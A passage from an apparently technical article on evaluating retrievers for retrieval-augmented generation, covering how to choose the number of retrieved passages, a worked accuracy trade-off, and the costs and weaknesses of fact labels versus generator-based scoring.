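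Their advice doesn't hold for every type of question. Scales, Schärli and Bousquet (2025), in *Evaluation of retrieval-based QA on QUEST-LOFT*, studied list questions over passages about 328 Wikipedia subjects, a corpus small enough to fit in one prompt. In the earlier results they cite, Gemini 1.5 Pro gave complete lists for 28% of questions when it received the whole corpus, which has perfect recall, and 35% when it received the top 40 results. With 100 questions, a seven-point gap could be chance, but Scales and colleagues corrected the reference answers, improved both methods and found a larger gap in favour of retrieval. The model dates from 2024, and newer ones may handle long prompts better.

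Whether a longer list helps depends on two effects:

change in accuracy = (share of questions whose evidence becomes complete × their gain) − (share of other questions × their loss)

Suppose going from 10 to 50 passages supplies the missing evidence for another 10% of questions and raises accuracy on those by 50 points. If the extra text lowers accuracy on the other 90% by 4 points, overall accuracy rises by 5 − 3.6 = 1.4 points. If it lowers accuracy on them by 6 points, overall accuracy falls by 0.4. Recall at *k* reflects only the gain on the 10%, so an evaluator who chooses *k* by recall will always choose the longest list.

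To choose *k*, the evaluator has to run the generator at several values on the same questions and count how many answers change from wrong to right and from right to wrong. Fact coverage can narrow the range first, since there is little reason to test a longer list that adds no new facts. When two values of *k* give accuracies too close to tell apart, the shorter list takes less compute. The evaluator has to repeat the test when the generator changes, because extra text reduces some models' accuracy more than others'.

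### Which labels to use

The choice is between labels that describe the documents and scores that describe their effect on one generator.

| Method | Reusable with a new retriever | Reusable with a new generator | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels for each required fact | Yes, except for unjudged documents | Yes | Ignores misleading text and what the model already knows |
| Answer from each document alone | Only for documents already tested | No | Misses documents that work only together |
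| Answer from the whole list | No | No | Doesn't show which document helped |

With 500 questions and 15 retrievers, testing each retriever's whole list of documents takes 7,500 generated answers. Testing each of the top 20 documents alone takes up to 150,000 short answers, though fewer if the retrievers return many of the same documents. Labelling facts in those 20 documents takes about as many judgments as testing them individually, but a team that changes its generator can keep the fact labels and must redo both sets of generated answers. Samuel and colleagues make this argument for scoring retrieval separately, and add that the generator introduces random variation that makes retrievers harder to compare.

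Those who prefer to measure the effect on the generator reply that a retriever is valuable only for the answers it leads to. Their best evidence is that label-based scores are lower when a retriever finds unlabelled evidence, and don't account for misleading passages. But the effect on answers is hard to measure too. Ghosh and colleagues used a filter to replace passages that lacked answer evidence with ones that had it, and two people who read a sample confirmed that the filter tended to keep useful evidence. Qwen3-30B scored the resulting answers 0.029 higher than answers produced after a random replacement of the same size, while Claude Sonnet 5 scored them about the same (−0.0003). Both models scored the same answers, but they agreed on whether the filter had helped or hurt for only 8 of the 18 topics.

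A high correlation can make a retrieval score look better than it is. *Evaluating RAG Metrics in Applied Contexts* (2026) found that a retrieval score called claim recall correlated at close to 0.7 with human ratings of the answers, but suggests that this is probably not entirely because the score measures retrieval well. Part of the correlation may arise because easy questions tend to have both easy-to-find evidence and good answers.

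For most teams, fact labels are the better choice because they last longer and show which facts are missing. Teams should use them to drop the retrievers that are clearly behind, then choose among the remaining three or four by running the real generator, with its production prompt, on questions not used in the first round. If none is clearly better, the team can reasonably take the cheapest or fastest one.

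A team that has reliable reference answers and uses one generator it doesn't plan to change has less need for fact labels and can compare whole retrieved lists directly. It still needs the labels for questions the system gets wrong, because a wrong answer doesn't show which fact was missing.
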